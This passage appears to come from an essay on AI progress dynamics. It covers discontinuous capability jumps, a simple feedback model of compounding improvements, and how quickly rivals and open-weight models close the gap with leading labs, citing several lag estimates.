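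Sudden jumps can also happen without a large insight. The first nuclear weapon required many advances, and most of them added nothing to its explosive yield until the whole device worked. An AI system that needs ten abilities to run a research project might go from useless to useful when it acquires the tenth, even if that last step is a minor improvement.

Feedback could also make one AI insight far more valuable than the rest. Suppose every improvement in AI leads to further improvements r times as large, which lead to others in the same proportion. If r is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − r) times the original, which is twice as large at r = 0.5 and ten times as large at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or above, the total has no limit in this model. A modest idea that raised r from 0.5 to 0.9 could therefore matter more than a large one that left r unchanged. Shortages of computing power or test results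 would presumably lower r eventually.

A jump in one company's results may also have nothing to do with new ideas. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several possible explanations for a burst of progress at Anthropic, including that the company was catching up after a slow period or had spent unusually heavily on training. Its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Extra spending brings progress forward, but a company can't keep multiplying its budget at the same rate.

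### From a jump to a lasting lead

A team that finds a large insight stays ahead only until its rivals copy it or make up for it in other ways. Rivals who don't know the insight and only multiply their computation by 4.2 each year would need about six months to offset a twofold gain, 19 months for a tenfold gain and more than three years for a hundredfold gain. Their own discoveries would shorten these times.

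The actual gaps are much shorter than three years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and measured how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. At release, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

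DeepSeek-R1 is the most relevant case because it was an early reasoning model, and the move to reasoning was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind at release. Rivals can evidently copy even a large advance within months, at least when they can see that it works.

Other measurements mostly agree. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds that this length has doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. But *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the shorter figures may understate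 the lag.

Short lags are evidence against a large secret advantage in the models on sale, but not in unreleased ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Distillation also lets a developer copy results without knowing the method behind them, so a rival may match today's product but lack the insight needed for the next one.

Companies try to protect what they know. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That suggests Anthropic holds information it believes rivals could use, although this might be many small findings rather than one large one. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, which also suggests that methods don't spread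 immediately.

Some advantages are harder to copy than an idea. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A competitor might learn how this works and still lack the users. Faster research can also make a short lead more valuable. If the leader progresses at twice the old rate, a four-month lead contains as much progress as an eight-month lead did before.

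Low computing requirements would make a lead easier to gain and to lose. If Byrnes is right that a graphics chip is enough, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was public. He still expects the first such system to have a decisive advantage, because he thinks only 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate an unimpressive prototype from superintelligence. A team of 30 could do that work in a year or less, so if rivals took four months to copy the method, that delay would cover a large part of the transition. If the work took millions of person-years, as the *AI 2027* scenario assumes, rivals would have far more time to notice and copy the method.
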